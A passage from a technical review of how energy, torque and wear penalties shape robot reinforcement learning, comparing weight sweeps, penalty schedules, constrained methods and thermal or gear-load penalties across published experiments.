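| Opening a bottle cap | 63% | 0% |
| Handling a pen | 66% | 38% |
| Average | 71% | 45% |

The average success rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than a third of its original value. Over half of that drop came from the bottle cap task, where every run with the added penalties failed. The hand that should have twisted the cap kept its fingers almost straight, which avoids unnecessary motion but makes it hard to grip anything. The other three drops are less certain. On the pen task, for example, success without the added penalties already varied between runs by a standard deviation of 43 points. The original reward already penalised large actions, so the experiment measured the effect of penalising effort further.

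Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *MoDem-V2*, tested a much wider range of weights and found none that made training safe. They varied a squared-torque penalty over three orders of magnitude on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. They added the penalty to MoDem, an algorithm that starts from ten demonstrations, learns to predict the results of actions from camera images, and plans with those predictions. A safety violation meant exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing on something with more than 100 newtons of force.

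The penalty reduced torque late in training, but torque still spiked sharply when the robot stopped copying the demonstrations and began to explore, and success dropped sharply at the same point. A robot learns from a penalty to avoid violent actions only after it has tried some, which is too late to protect the hardware. On the hardest task, turning a water bottle upright in the hand, learning stalled completely. These tasks give a reward only when the object is in place, whereas the torque penalty applies at every step. A robot that rarely succeeds therefore gets much more practice at reducing torque than at handling the bottle, which may explain the stall.

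### The case for penalties as guidance

Many roboticists see an energy penalty as a useful guide to how a robot should move. A speed command leaves most of the motion unspecified, since a robot can travel at 1 metre per second by trotting, hopping or tapping its feet very fast, and earn the same task reward each way. Fu and colleagues argue from biology that animals spend much of their energy on moving, so evolution should favour economical gaits, and that horses change gait as they speed up because a different gait then uses less energy. They therefore treat minimum work as a natural constraint that can replace the artificial rules designers write about foot clearance and slipping.

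The ablation by Fu and colleagues supports the part of the argument that concerns gaits. The robot trained with PPO at an energy weight of 0.04 produced the walk, trot and bounce described earlier. Without the energy term, it tapped its feet rapidly at all three speeds, and one of the three simulated robots fell off the terrain after four seconds. Fu and colleagues expected such tapping to burn out real motors. The penalised gaits also used 65, 47 and 3 per cent less energy per metre at the low, middle and high speeds than a conventional controller programmed with the same gaits, although that controller was not designed to save energy.

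Biologists compare gaits across body sizes with the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and hip height. The robot's three gaits had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the values of 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. The match partly reflects the researchers' choice of speeds, because they picked the three target speeds in advance and trained a separate policy for each.

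The 2024 Go1 experiment answers that objection because a single policy covered the whole range of speeds. At an energy weight of 1, the robot walked at up to about 1.1 metres per second and trotted at up to about 1.7. At higher speeds it trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. At a weight of 0, it bounced on all four legs at every speed. The penalised robot also followed a circle of 2-metre radius more closely, because it made fewer movements unrelated to the command.

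*LoComposition* (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale, using PPO, a simulated Unitree Go2 and 12 seeds per setting. The researchers wanted the energy term to select among gaits that already do the job, without rules about how long a foot stays in the air. Adding the term changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot and cut its cost of transport (energy divided by weight times distance) from 1.18 to 0.28. The average speed error rose only from 0.17 to 0.19 metres per second, but the robot handled rough ground less well, reaching a terrain difficulty of 3.11 instead of 3.72. When the researchers repeated the comparison with constraints on foot timing, the term reduced terrain difficulty from 3.33 to 2.65 and cost of transport from 0.94 to 0.43.

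Mahankali and colleagues make the stronger claim that an energy penalty can improve performance on the task itself. They trained a simulated Go1 with PPO at nine weights from 0 to 0.02, with three seeds per weight. The robot had to move at least as fast as a commanded speed of up to 1 metre per second, over ground with a roughness of up to 15 centimetres. Training did better with the energy term than without it, and they chose a weight of 0.005. They suggest that, besides improving exploration, the penalty may make it easier to work out which actions earned the reward.

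The result reversed on a different task. When the robot had to run straight ahead as fast as possible over ground with 5-centimetre roughness, every positive penalty weight made it slower.

| Weight | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (m/s) | 2.12 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

Even the lightest penalty reduced peak speed by 27 per cent, and a penalty fifty times heavier reduced it no further. A shift in the optimum can't easily explain this. At a weight of 0.0001, drawing 100 watts subtracts 0.01 from the reward per step, while each extra metre per second adds up to 1. The unpenalised robot was 0.57 metres per second faster, so it would have had to draw about 5,700 watts more before the slower gait scored higher. That is far above the 800-watt limit at which the researchers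 ended episodes in a related task. The calculation is rough because it uses peak speeds, but it suggests that the slower robots had learned gaits that were poor even by the penalised reward. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached 2.86 metres per second with the same energy term, which shows that much faster gaits were possible.

Mahankali and colleagues are probably right that an energy penalty can change what the learning algorithm finds, apart from any change in what is optimal. Their results show this effect in both directions.

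### Why the same penalty helps one robot and harms another

The effect of an effort penalty depends largely on how far the robot's effort exceeds what the task requires. DoubleBee is a robot that drives on two wheels and can lift itself with two propellers. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, calculated that its wheel motors are too weak to climb a 6-centimetre step, equal to the wheel radius, from a standstill unless the propellers carry about 46 per cent of its weight. Thrust above that level is mostly waste, and a penalty can remove it. In simulation, their trained policy drew about 27 per cent less power at this height than the best fixed thrust. They also varied the weight of the energy penalty and found a trade-off between efficiency and reliability.

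Peri and colleagues' tasks fit this account. Sitting needs little torque, so a torque penalty mainly removes waste. A running dog has much less torque to spare. Flailing legs and tapping feet also waste energy, so penalising energy use improves many gaits even though it lowers top speed.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Fu and colleagues' robots first learned to stand still, at around training round 500 of 15,000, and only then began to move. A heavier penalty could have kept them standing still. Li and colleagues did not expect energy minimisation alone to discover climbing, so they trained DoubleBee for 1,900 rounds without the energy penalty and added it once the robot could climb. They started from that same policy for every weight they tested. Their ablation therefore measures how a penalty affects a skill the robot already has, and does not test whether the robot could have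 learned the skill under the penalty.

Sometimes an effort penalty speeds up learning from the start. In tests by Peri and colleagues, a simulated humanoid learned to walk and run in fewer training steps with a penalty weight of 0.1 than with the benchmark's standard reward. However, the standard reward also includes some energy penalties, so the tests compared two ways of penalizing effort and did not include a humanoid trained without a penalty.

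Terrain can make an energy penalty help or hurt. Fu and colleagues found that the penalty worked only on bumpy ground. On perfectly flat ground, every training run ended in an unnatural and unstable gait. Bumps force a robot to lift its feet, which an energy penalty otherwise discourages. But rough ground also demands effort in particular places. When *LoComposition* removed the terrain map and kept the energy penalty, the difficulty the robot could handle fell from 3.11 to 1.4 and it barely walked. The paper concludes that a robot has to see the ground ahead to save energy on easy stretches and spend it on steps. However, the comparison has no blind robot trained without the penalty, so part of the drop may come from blindness alone.

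### Limits of the sweeps

A sweep doesn't show what happens between the weights it tests. The running dog switches from running to crawling somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold gap. The sprinting Go1's peak speed had already dropped at the lightest weight tried, so it is unknown whether a lighter one would have been harmless. Some changes are abrupt. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a series of experiments on a walking quadruped, a stability penalty improved speed tracking up to a weight of 10 and ruined it at 12.

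That series also shows why researchers have to measure task success separately from reward. Larger weights on speed tracking raised the reward, because they multiplied it, but made tracking worse. The evidence on effort is harder to interpret. Training became unstable in a group of runs with a doubled torque penalty, but those runs also added a term for left-right symmetry and changed other weights, so the torque penalty may not have been the cause.

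Testing at only one speed can also miss a failure. The Solo12 table covers a single commanded speed. The Go1 trained at a weight of 1.5 would have passed a test at that speed, since it stopped moving only when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second.

None of these experiments measured wear. They measured torque or power in a simulator, where parts don't wear out and a robot can lower either figure in ways that would break a real machine. One *LoComposition* policy, trained with the energy penalty but without the limits on torque, joint speed and posture, exploited flaws in the simulator and broke at least one limit in 53 per cent of steps. Its cost of transport was 1.53, worse than that of the policy trained with the limits but no energy penalty. While testing their own training method, Peri and colleagues saw a simulated Go2 reduce its total torque by walking on two legs and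 dragging the others, which on a hard floor would spare the motors but wear down the feet.

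## Experiments that rank the task above the penalty

A weight sweep needs a full training run for every weight, and a weight that suits one task can ruin another, as happened with the running dog. Several groups have therefore tried to design training so that the robot learns the task first and saves effort only where the task allows it.

### Penalties that grow during training

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) arrived at the idea of a growing penalty after constant penalties failed. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, they trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A low penalty on joint torque and velocity gave unnatural motion, while a high one made the robot stand still. They describe standing still as a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than any similar behaviour but worse than some quite different one. Suppose the robot's first clumsy steps gain 0.1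 in task reward and incur 0.2 in penalties. Standing still scores 0, so training makes the steps less likely before they can improve. With the penalty at 0.3 of its full strength, the same steps score +0.04, so training makes them more likely.

Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every cost by a factor k, apart from the costs that define the task, such as the error in speed. The factor starts at 0.3, and after each round of training its new value is

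k(next) = k^0.997

It reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The starting value must be low enough that the robot doesn't stand still, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred rounds.

Given random speed commands, the trained ANYmal had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second and used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 0.231 metres per second and 97 watts for the best earlier controller. But the earlier controller relied on a hand-built model of the robot, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

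*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* isolates the effect of increasing the penalties gradually. The researchers trained three seeds with a penalty factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1 and three with full penalties from the start. The robots that faced full penalties from the start kept them low but followed the commanded speed poorly, learned more slowly, and varied more from run to run. Another group trained with the gradual increase but met rough ground from the beginning instead of near the end, and it also kept penalties low and tracked speed poorly. Increasing the penalties gradually apparently helps only if the robot can learn the task while they are still lightly weighted.

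Both schedules follow a timetable, regardless of what the robot has learned. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) ties the penalty to performance instead. The researchers trained separate controllers for about 1,000 computer-generated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, too many to tune one by one. The penalty factor starts at 0. It rises by 0.01 whenever a robot finishes an episode without falling and with an average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and otherwise drops by 0.01. The researchers report that this made training less sensitive to the exact weights. One set of weights worked for every robot, although the researchers changed four of the weights for the humanoids to improve their gait.

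The threshold may be too loose at low speeds. A robot told to walk at 0.3 metres per second can pass by standing still, because its error is only 0.3 metres per second. At faster commands, a motionless robot fails the test, which reduces its penalties.

A timetable also cannot change which policy is best once the penalty reaches full strength. At a weight of 4, standing was the best of the four gaits in the earlier table, so a schedule that ends at 4 only delays when a perfect learner stops walking. A performance-based schedule lowers the factor after every failure, so it can settle below full strength. In effect, it searches for the heaviest penalty under which the robot still passes the test.

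### Two policies and an adjustable weight

Mahankali and colleagues wrote that kind of goal down as a formal problem:

minimise F(π), subject to J(π) = the highest task return of any policy

Nobody knows the highest task return in advance. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it by training a second policy, π′, that ignores energy. Each round has four steps:

1. Both policies run in the simulator.
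2. The algorithm updates π′ to raise the task return alone.
3. It updates π to raise αJ − F, where α is an adjustable multiplier.
4. It raises α if π earns less task return than π′, and lowers α if π earns more.

Maximising αJ − F selects the same policy as maximising J − F/α, so the penalty weight is 1/α. When α doubles from 200 to 400, the weight halves from 0.005 to 0.0025. α rises whenever the energy-saving policy falls behind on the task, which reduces the penalty weight.

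On flat ground, EIPO earned more task reward than ordinary PPO with any of the fixed weights, at every commanded speed up to 1 metre per second. At low speeds, it used somewhat more energy than PPO with the best fixed weight. On rough ground, it matched PPO with the best fixed weight at low commanded speeds and beat it above 0.4 metres per second, with less energy per metre.

The sprinting test is harder to interpret because EIPO's robot ran about a third faster than the one PPO trained without an energy penalty. A policy that obeys the constraint can at best equal the highest possible task return, so the unpenalised policy must have been well short of optimal, and the constraint alone cannot explain why EIPO did better. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the changing weight helped. EIPO also runs two policies in each round, so it may have had more simulated practice in the same number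 of rounds.

On a real Unitree Go1 robot, the sprinting policy trained with EIPO reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended. The comparison policy, trained with a fixed penalty weight of 0.01, peaked at about 1.5 metres per second, but it had been among the slowest in simulation. The researchers judged the faster, unpenalised policies unsafe to deploy, so the real-world test doesn't compare EIPO with the strongest alternative.

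EIPO only partly removes the need for a sweep. Mahankali and colleagues used different starting weights, 0.005 for flat ground and 0.0002 for rough ground and sprinting. They also kept the survival bonus in the energy term to discourage ending episodes early.

### Limits on torque instead of charges for it

EIPO minimises energy use subject to a constraint on task performance. An engineer worried about broken motors may instead want a robot that performs as well as it can within a fixed torque limit. Among the four gaits, EIPO's rule selects running, while a wear limit of 5 per episode selects jogging.

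Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with two kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint caps the share of time steps in which something undesirable happens, such as a joint exceeding its motor's rated torque. An average constraint caps the mean of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides on the ground. These limits have physical units, and an engineer can read many of them from the robot's description file, whereas a penalty weight has no such natural value.

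Their algorithm maximises

J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t

Here Cₖ is the expected discounted total of the k-th limited quantity, dₖ is its limit and t controls the steepness. The logarithm changes slowly when the margin below the limit is large and falls steeply as the margin approaches zero. Before the division by t, it is 0 with a margin of 1, −2.3 with a margin of 0.1 and −4.6 with a margin of 0.01. The logarithm is undefined when a limit is broken, and an untrained robot breaks most of them, so the algorithm temporarily moves each limit to just above the robot's current level and tightens it as the robot improves.

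Kim and colleagues' use of constraints worked on six quadrupeds and one biped, and they changed only one reward coefficient between robots, the weight on squared torque. A torque limit prevents dangerous peaks but doesn't discourage wasted effort below the limit, so they kept an ordinary torque penalty in the reward, alongside speed tracking and smoothness. They found its weight by trial and error on one robot, divided it by relative mass for the others, and then adjusted it after watching them move. The constraints replaced much of the tuning, but the reward still traded speed against torque.

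Limits on averages also leave a gap, since the coin-tossing robot would satisfy one while exceeding it in half its episodes.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", acted on violations at each step. When the robot breaks a limit, their method cuts the reward for that step and all later steps by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. The simulated robot itself carries on. For a single limit,

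δ = p × (excess over the limit / largest recent excess)

and if the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. With p = 0.25 and an excess half as large as the recent maximum, δ is 0.125. Ten such steps in a row leave only 26 per cent of the reward that follows. The designer chooses p for each limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for knee collisions, body collisions and hard foot impacts. For torque and most other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of training.

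Their simulated test on flat ground, with four seeds, shows why the graded version matters. When they set p to 1 for all of the more than 60 limits, the robot earned zero reward, because an untrained policy that loses all reward at the first violation gets no signal about how to improve. CaT earned an average total of 682.9, with some joint over its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. N-P3O, an earlier algorithm for training under constraints, earned 593.2 and exceeded the torque limits 8 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran CaT policies on a real Solo12, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

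CaT explicitly assumes that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, an agent could escape later penalties by breaking a limit, just as it could by falling early.

### Removing the conflicting part of each learning step

Peri and colleagues intervened at a lower level, in the small change that training makes to the policy's parameters at every step. Their method, Projecting Energy Gradients (PEGrad), learns one value function for the task and another for energy. From these it computes r, the direction in parameter space that improves the task fastest, and e, the direction that reduces energy use fastest. It then subtracts the part of e that lies along r:

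e⊥ = e − (r·e / r·r) r

The remainder, e⊥, is at right angles to r. If e⊥ is longer than r, the method shrinks it to r's length. The method then updates the policy in the direction r + e⊥.

Take a policy with just two parameters, with r = (4, 3) and e = (−5, 5). Then r·e = −5 and r·r = 25, so

e⊥ = (−5, 5) + 0.2 × (4, 3) = (−4.2, 5.6)

This has length 7 and r has length 5, so e⊥ shrinks to (−3, 4), and the combined step is (1, 7). Multiplying a step by r estimates how much it improves the task, and multiplying it by e estimates how much energy it saves:

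| Step | Direction | Task improvement | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (4, 3) | 25 | −5 |
| PEGrad | (1, 7) | 25 | 30 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | (−1, 8) | 20 | 45 |
| Fixed weight of 5 | (−21, 28) | 0 | 245 |

PEGrad saves energy while keeping all of the estimated improvement in the task. A fixed penalty weight of 1 loses a fifth of that improvement, and any weight above 5 makes task performance worse.

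Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on the same ten simulated tasks they used to test fixed weights, six with animal-like robots and four with a humanoid. They report that PEGrad reduced energy use, again measured as total torque, by an average of 64 per cent compared with no penalty, at similar task returns. However, their conclusion gives the figure as "up to 64%". On four of the six tasks with animal-like robots, PEGrad found a better combination of return and torque than any fixed weight they tried.

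Peri and colleagues also tried a version of PCGrad, an older method that removes part of e only when it conflicts with r. It earned almost no reward on any of the four humanoid tasks, and the humanoid fell, barely using its motors. They suspect this happened because the version didn't cap the length of the energy step. If so, the cap may matter as much as the projection.

The researchers tested PEGrad on a real Unitree Go2 against a torque penalty with a hand-tuned weight. When walking at 0.5 metres per second on a rubber floor, the robot drew 20 per cent less current and used 16 per cent less torque with PEGrad. For standing, the two methods were about equal. Outdoors, the robot drew 25 per cent less current on concrete and 8 per cent less on grass with PEGrad, averaged over two trials. These figures are averages over time, not distance, and the researchers noticed that the robot sometimes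 walked more slowly than commanded outdoors. A slower robot can draw less current on average but still use as much charge to cover the same distance.

The mathematical guarantee holds only close to the current parameters, because it approximates the task return as a flat slope when the slope actually curves. Suppose the points of equal task return form circles around the best parameters. A step at right angles to r follows the tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle, where the task return is lower. From a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the centre, and a step of 0.5 adds 0.25. Small steps therefore keep the error small, and the next task update can correct some of it. Adam, the optimiser that Peri and colleagues used, also rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the energy part of the actual step may not stay at right angles to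 r.

The cap also shrinks the permitted energy step as the policy approaches the best task return, because r shrinks towards zero. In principle, this can stop the search for energy savings among policies that do the task equally well, even though savings there wouldn't reduce the task return. But r is computed from small samples of experience, and in practice it never quite reaches zero.

### Paying for arrival instead of speed

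A designer can also remove much of the conflict by changing the task reward. Robots that track a commanded speed gain or lose task reward at every step, so any slowing down to save effort counts against them. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* gives the robot a target 1 to 5 metres away and six seconds to reach it. The task reward arrives only in the last second:

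task reward = 1 / (1 + distance²)

Penalties for torque, joint acceleration, foot acceleration, collisions and abrupt actions apply throughout. The robot can choose its own path, pace and gait without affecting the task reward, as long as it arrives on time.

The researchers compared this reward with speed tracking and with a reward given at every step for closeness to the target, using the same penalties and weights. The table gives the hardest terrain that each simulated robot crossed in at least 95 per cent of attempts.

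| Terrain | Speed tracking | Closeness at every step | Closeness in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The difference arises because the robot has to speed up before a jump and slow down after it, and speed tracking penalises both. On flat ground, effort, measured as squared torque per metre, was lower with the end-of-episode reward than with speed tracking at low speeds and about the same at high speeds.

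The paper states that reducing the penalties does not counteract the main reward in this design. That is true of how the robot travels, but the penalties can still discourage it from setting out. Before any scaling, a robot that stays 5 metres from the target earns 0.04 and one that arrives earns 1, so the robot gains 0.96 by making the trip. From 1 metre away, it gains only 0.5, because staying put already earns 0.5. If the effort penalty for that shorter trip exceeds 0.5, the best policy is to stay.

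With a sparse reward, a robot may never reach the target by chance, so the researchers added a temporary reward for moving towards it and removed this once the task reward reached half its maximum. Training was also so unstable that changing the random seed could make a run fail. To learn to stop properly, the robot had to be rewarded over a full second at the end. With a shorter period, it learned to lean or leap towards the target at the last moment, which would crash a real robot.

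### Potential-based terms on a humanoid

Potential-based terms are the only additions to the reward that provably leave the task's optimal policies unchanged, which could make them a natural way to put the task first. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested them in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* on a simulated MIT Humanoid that had to run. They added three terms, for upright posture, body height and leg alignment, either as ordinary rewards or in potential-based form, and trained each version ten times.

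The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return on the original reward. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 against 1.9 for the ordinary version. The clearest difference appeared when the weights ranged from a tenth to ten times their normal values. Changing the weights of the potential-based terms hardly affected performance, whereas large weights on the ordinary terms reduced it. A strong reward for staying upright reduced it most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

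One detail explains part of this tolerance and also weakens the guarantee. Training was unstable with the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 inside the added term while keeping 0.99 for the return. The terms then no longer cancel completely. If the episode doesn't end, their discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − 0.99) × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …]

The part in brackets is what an ordinary reward of Φ would contribute. The altered term therefore affects the optimum like an ordinary reward at 1 per cent of its weight, and a tenfold increase raises that to only 10 per cent.

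The experiment kept the torque and smoothness penalties in ordinary form throughout. This was the right choice if the aim was to limit effort, because a true potential-based term cannot make the optimal policy gentler. The results support using potential-based terms to guide posture, but they provide no direct evidence about how heavily to penalise torque.

### What each method takes for granted

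None of these methods removes judgement from reward design. Each needs something else to be true.

| Method | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Penalties on a timetable | The full penalty still leaves the task worth doing |
| Penalties tied to performance | Passing the test means that the robot did the task |
| EIPO | The second policy gets close to the best task return |
| Limits | The designer knows a safe value for each quantity |
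| PEGrad | Steps are small and the task gradient is accurate |
| Reward at the end of the episode | The final state shows success, and the robot can find it |

Apart from the limits, all of these methods also depend on the designer putting the right terms on the task side. This matters more than with a fixed weight, because a method that protects the task reward also protects any mistakes in it. For example, if the real goal is for the robot to cross a gap, a rule that ranks speed tracking first will preserve the steady pace that makes the jump difficult.

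Peri and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried PEGrad with conventional rewards for gait style. One policy straightened the robot's legs to reduce torque, which left the joints little room to move, and kept up speed with short, rapid steps. With a reward for left-right symmetry, the robot hopped. They obtained a usable gait by adding a learned reward for resembling the factory controller's movements. They set the weights for that reward and for the penalties on body tilt and vertical motion by hand, so only the energy term needed no tuning. They propose ranking all the objectives and projecting each one in turn, so a designer would have to decide, for instance, whether symmetry matters more than a level body.

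In simulation, their unpenalised Go2 policy performed the task about as well as the two energy-saving policies. On the real floor, it made large, unsafe jumps and failed to cover 3.7 metres. A designer who relied on the simulated task reward would have had no reason to prefer the safer policies. In this case, the pressure to save energy produced safer behaviour that the task reward alone did not.

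## Reports from physical robots: what a wear penalty measures

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of a penalty added in response to broken hardware. A small humanoid robot, 51 centimetres tall and weighing 3.5 kilograms, learned to play one-on-one soccer in simulation, and the finished policy then controlled the real robot without further training. Under some policies, the robot ran and kicked so hard that the impacts broke gears in its knees.

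The team responded by penalising the time integral of torque peaks above 5 newton-metres at the knees. The simulated motors could exert at most 4.1 newton-metres, so they would not reach the threshold on their own, and this version of the penalty applies to impacts but not to ordinary walking. However, the paper's table of rewards lists the term as the magnitude of the torque at the knees, with no threshold. That version would penalise every step, and would encourage the robot to use its knees less as well as to land more softly.

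The robot also leaned forward in simulation, which made it faster, but a real robot that leaned this way often fell. The team therefore added a reward for keeping the body within 11.5 degrees of upright.

With both terms in place, the policies "rarely broke knee gears" and were still fast and effective. The real robot walked at 0.57 metres per second and got up from the floor in 0.93 seconds, compared with 0.20 metres per second and 2.52 seconds for a scripted controller that the team had tuned for the same robot. Given ten seconds to get up and score, it scored in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

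How much each term contributed is unknown because the team tested removing only two reward terms, both for speed. It considered the others necessary for transfer to the real robot or for defining the task. The paper gives no count of broken gears before or after the change. It also doesn't say how fast a policy without the knee penalty ran on the real robot, so the comparison with the scripted controller doesn't show how much the penalty slowed the robot. The team had also altered the hardware, with bumpers on the torso, new forearms and hip joints that spread the load more evenly. None of these changes strengthened the knees, so the penalty remains the most likely reason that the gears lasted longer. The hips, which the penalty did not cover, still worked loose, and the robots needed regular maintenance.

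### How measures of wear disagree

Other teams give more general reasons for penalising torque. Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, penalised squared torque to prevent motor damage and save energy. Zhuang and colleagues point out that parkour drives a humanoid's motors to their maximum capacity. Their reward has separate penalties for torque, squared mechanical power and contact forces above a threshold.

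Even a penalty meant to treat all joints alike can favour some of them. Zhuang and colleagues divided each torque by the joint's controller gain before squaring it. The knee has a gain of 320 and a maximum torque of 300 newton-metres, so at that maximum it contributes (300/320)² = 0.88 to the penalty. The joint that rotates the leg at the hip has a gain of only 60 and a maximum torque of 200 newton-metres, so it contributes 11.1 at its maximum, nearly 13 times as much. Dividing by maximum torque instead would have made the two joints' contributions equal at maximum torque.

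The larger difficulty is that torque, power and impacts cause different kinds of damage. Imagine one joint making three motions, each lasting one second:

- It holds a steady load of 4 newton-metres without moving.
- It turns at 5 radians per second against a load of 2 newton-metres.
- It turns at 2 radians per second against a load of 1 newton-metre, except for a hundredth of a second when an impact raises the load to 20.

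The table adds up four measures over the second.

| Motion | Squared torque | Absolute torque | Mechanical work (joules) | Torque in excess of 5 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swing | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Impact | 4.99 | 1.19 | 2.38 | 0.15 |

Holding is the worst of the three by squared torque and the best by mechanical work. The swing is gentler than the impact by squared torque but harsher by absolute torque. The impact, the motion most likely to break a gear, stands out only in the last column. If the reward counts only the torque that the motor exerts, it leaves out the torque from the impact, and the third motion then scores 1 on both torque measures and looks the gentlest.

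Squared torque is the best guide to heat of the four. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, describes a test in which a heavy load held the joints still while the motors kept pushing. Mechanical power was close to zero because the joints were not moving, but the motors of the robot's lighter version still reached their limit of 72 °C, and the robot shut down after about 30 minutes.

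Lee and colleagues' robot, which has a wheel on each leg, shows the same disagreement in ordinary use. It covered 8.3 kilometres of a Zurich district, mostly by driving. They calculated its cost of transport from positive mechanical power alone. The leg joints contributed only about 0.01 to this figure while the robot drove, compared with roughly 0.34 for a similar robot that walked. Yet the average squared torque in the leg joints was only 16 per cent lower than in the walking robot, because the legs still had to hold the body up. A reward that counted only mechanical power would have barely penalised the use of those joints, even though their motors continued to heat up.

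Mechanical power also understates the drain on the battery. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) includes a power penalty among several effort terms in the reward, but that penalty counts only mechanical power. The researchers calculated the losses in the windings and gears separately when they analysed the trained gait. The Solo12 experiments reduced this gap by penalising motor heating and joint friction together.

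For the gradual loss of material, engineers often use Archard's equation:

volume worn away = k × load × sliding distance / hardness

Here k is a constant that depends on the materials and lubrication. If the force between two gear teeth is proportional to torque, and the distance they slide is proportional to the joint's rotation, then wear is proportional to torque times rotation, which is the absolute mechanical work in the table. A penalty on absolute mechanical power is therefore also a crude penalty on gear wear. Many designers count only positive power, which leaves out braking. That makes sense for a battery that recovers no energy from braking, but gear teeth also slide under load when a joint brakes.

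None of these sums tracks the risk of fracture exactly, not even the soccer team's integral of torque peaks, which was meant to prevent such damage. An excess of 15 newton-metres for 0.01 seconds adds 0.15 to the last column, and so does an excess of 1 newton-metre for 0.15 seconds. A gear that breaks at an excess of 15 newton-metres would survive the second load but not the first.

### Penalties on temperature and gear load

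Some recent designs model the threatened part more directly. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking version of the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, whose heavy head rests on small motors inside a slim, costumed neck. These motors often overheated in early experiments. The team modelled their temperature T as

rate of heating = −α(T − surrounding temperature) + β × torque²

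and fitted the constants to measurements. The reward penalises a neck motor only when it heats faster than γ(T_max − T), where T_max is the highest permitted temperature. With an invented γ of 0.1 per second and a limit of 80 °C, a motor at 30 °C may warm by 5 degrees per second without penalty. At 75 °C it may warm by only half a degree per second, and above 80 °C it has to cool. The policy also receives the temperatures as inputs, so it can use a cool motor freely and spare a hot one.

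An ordinary torque penalty doesn't make this distinction, because it is the same for a given torque at any temperature. Olaf's reward included one, on the same squared torque that drives heating in the model. It was apparently not enough, since a neck motor still reached 100 °C within 40 seconds without the temperature term. With the term, the motor heated more slowly and the head followed its intended motion slightly less accurately.

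A similar approach kept a Unitree A1, a commercial quadruped, running longer. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, loaded the robot with 3 kilograms. Under the baseline policy, it overheated and stopped after about 7 minutes. Under a policy that took motor temperatures into account, it ran for over 27 minutes and followed commands about as well as it had under the baseline.

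*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) describes a penalty that stays near zero while the motors are cool and grows exponentially above about 50 °C. The penalty depends on how the robot's behaviour changes the temperature, so a robot whose motors are already hot is penalised for heating them further but not for their starting temperature. This should reduce the conflict with the task, because most of the time the robot gains almost nothing by walking less. The conflict returns during long or heavy work, when the robot may have to slow down if it can't cool its motors another way.

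Protecting gears requires a different measure. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 12.45-kilogram one-legged robot to do a front flip. In early tests, the landing broke a sun gear, the central gear of the ankle's transmission. Softer contact with the ground might not have prevented this, because the ankle's two motors share a linkage that can redistribute impact forces. The team therefore calculated how much of each contact force reached each motor's transmission and added a penalty that rises steeply as that load nears a limit.

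Because a landing is so brief, a policy might still incur one severe overload to gain the reward that follows. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues gave the simulated episode a 50 per cent chance of ending whenever the load passed a critical value. Ending the episode removes all later reward, as a broken gear would on the real robot. As with falls, this discourages overloads only if the later reward is positive.

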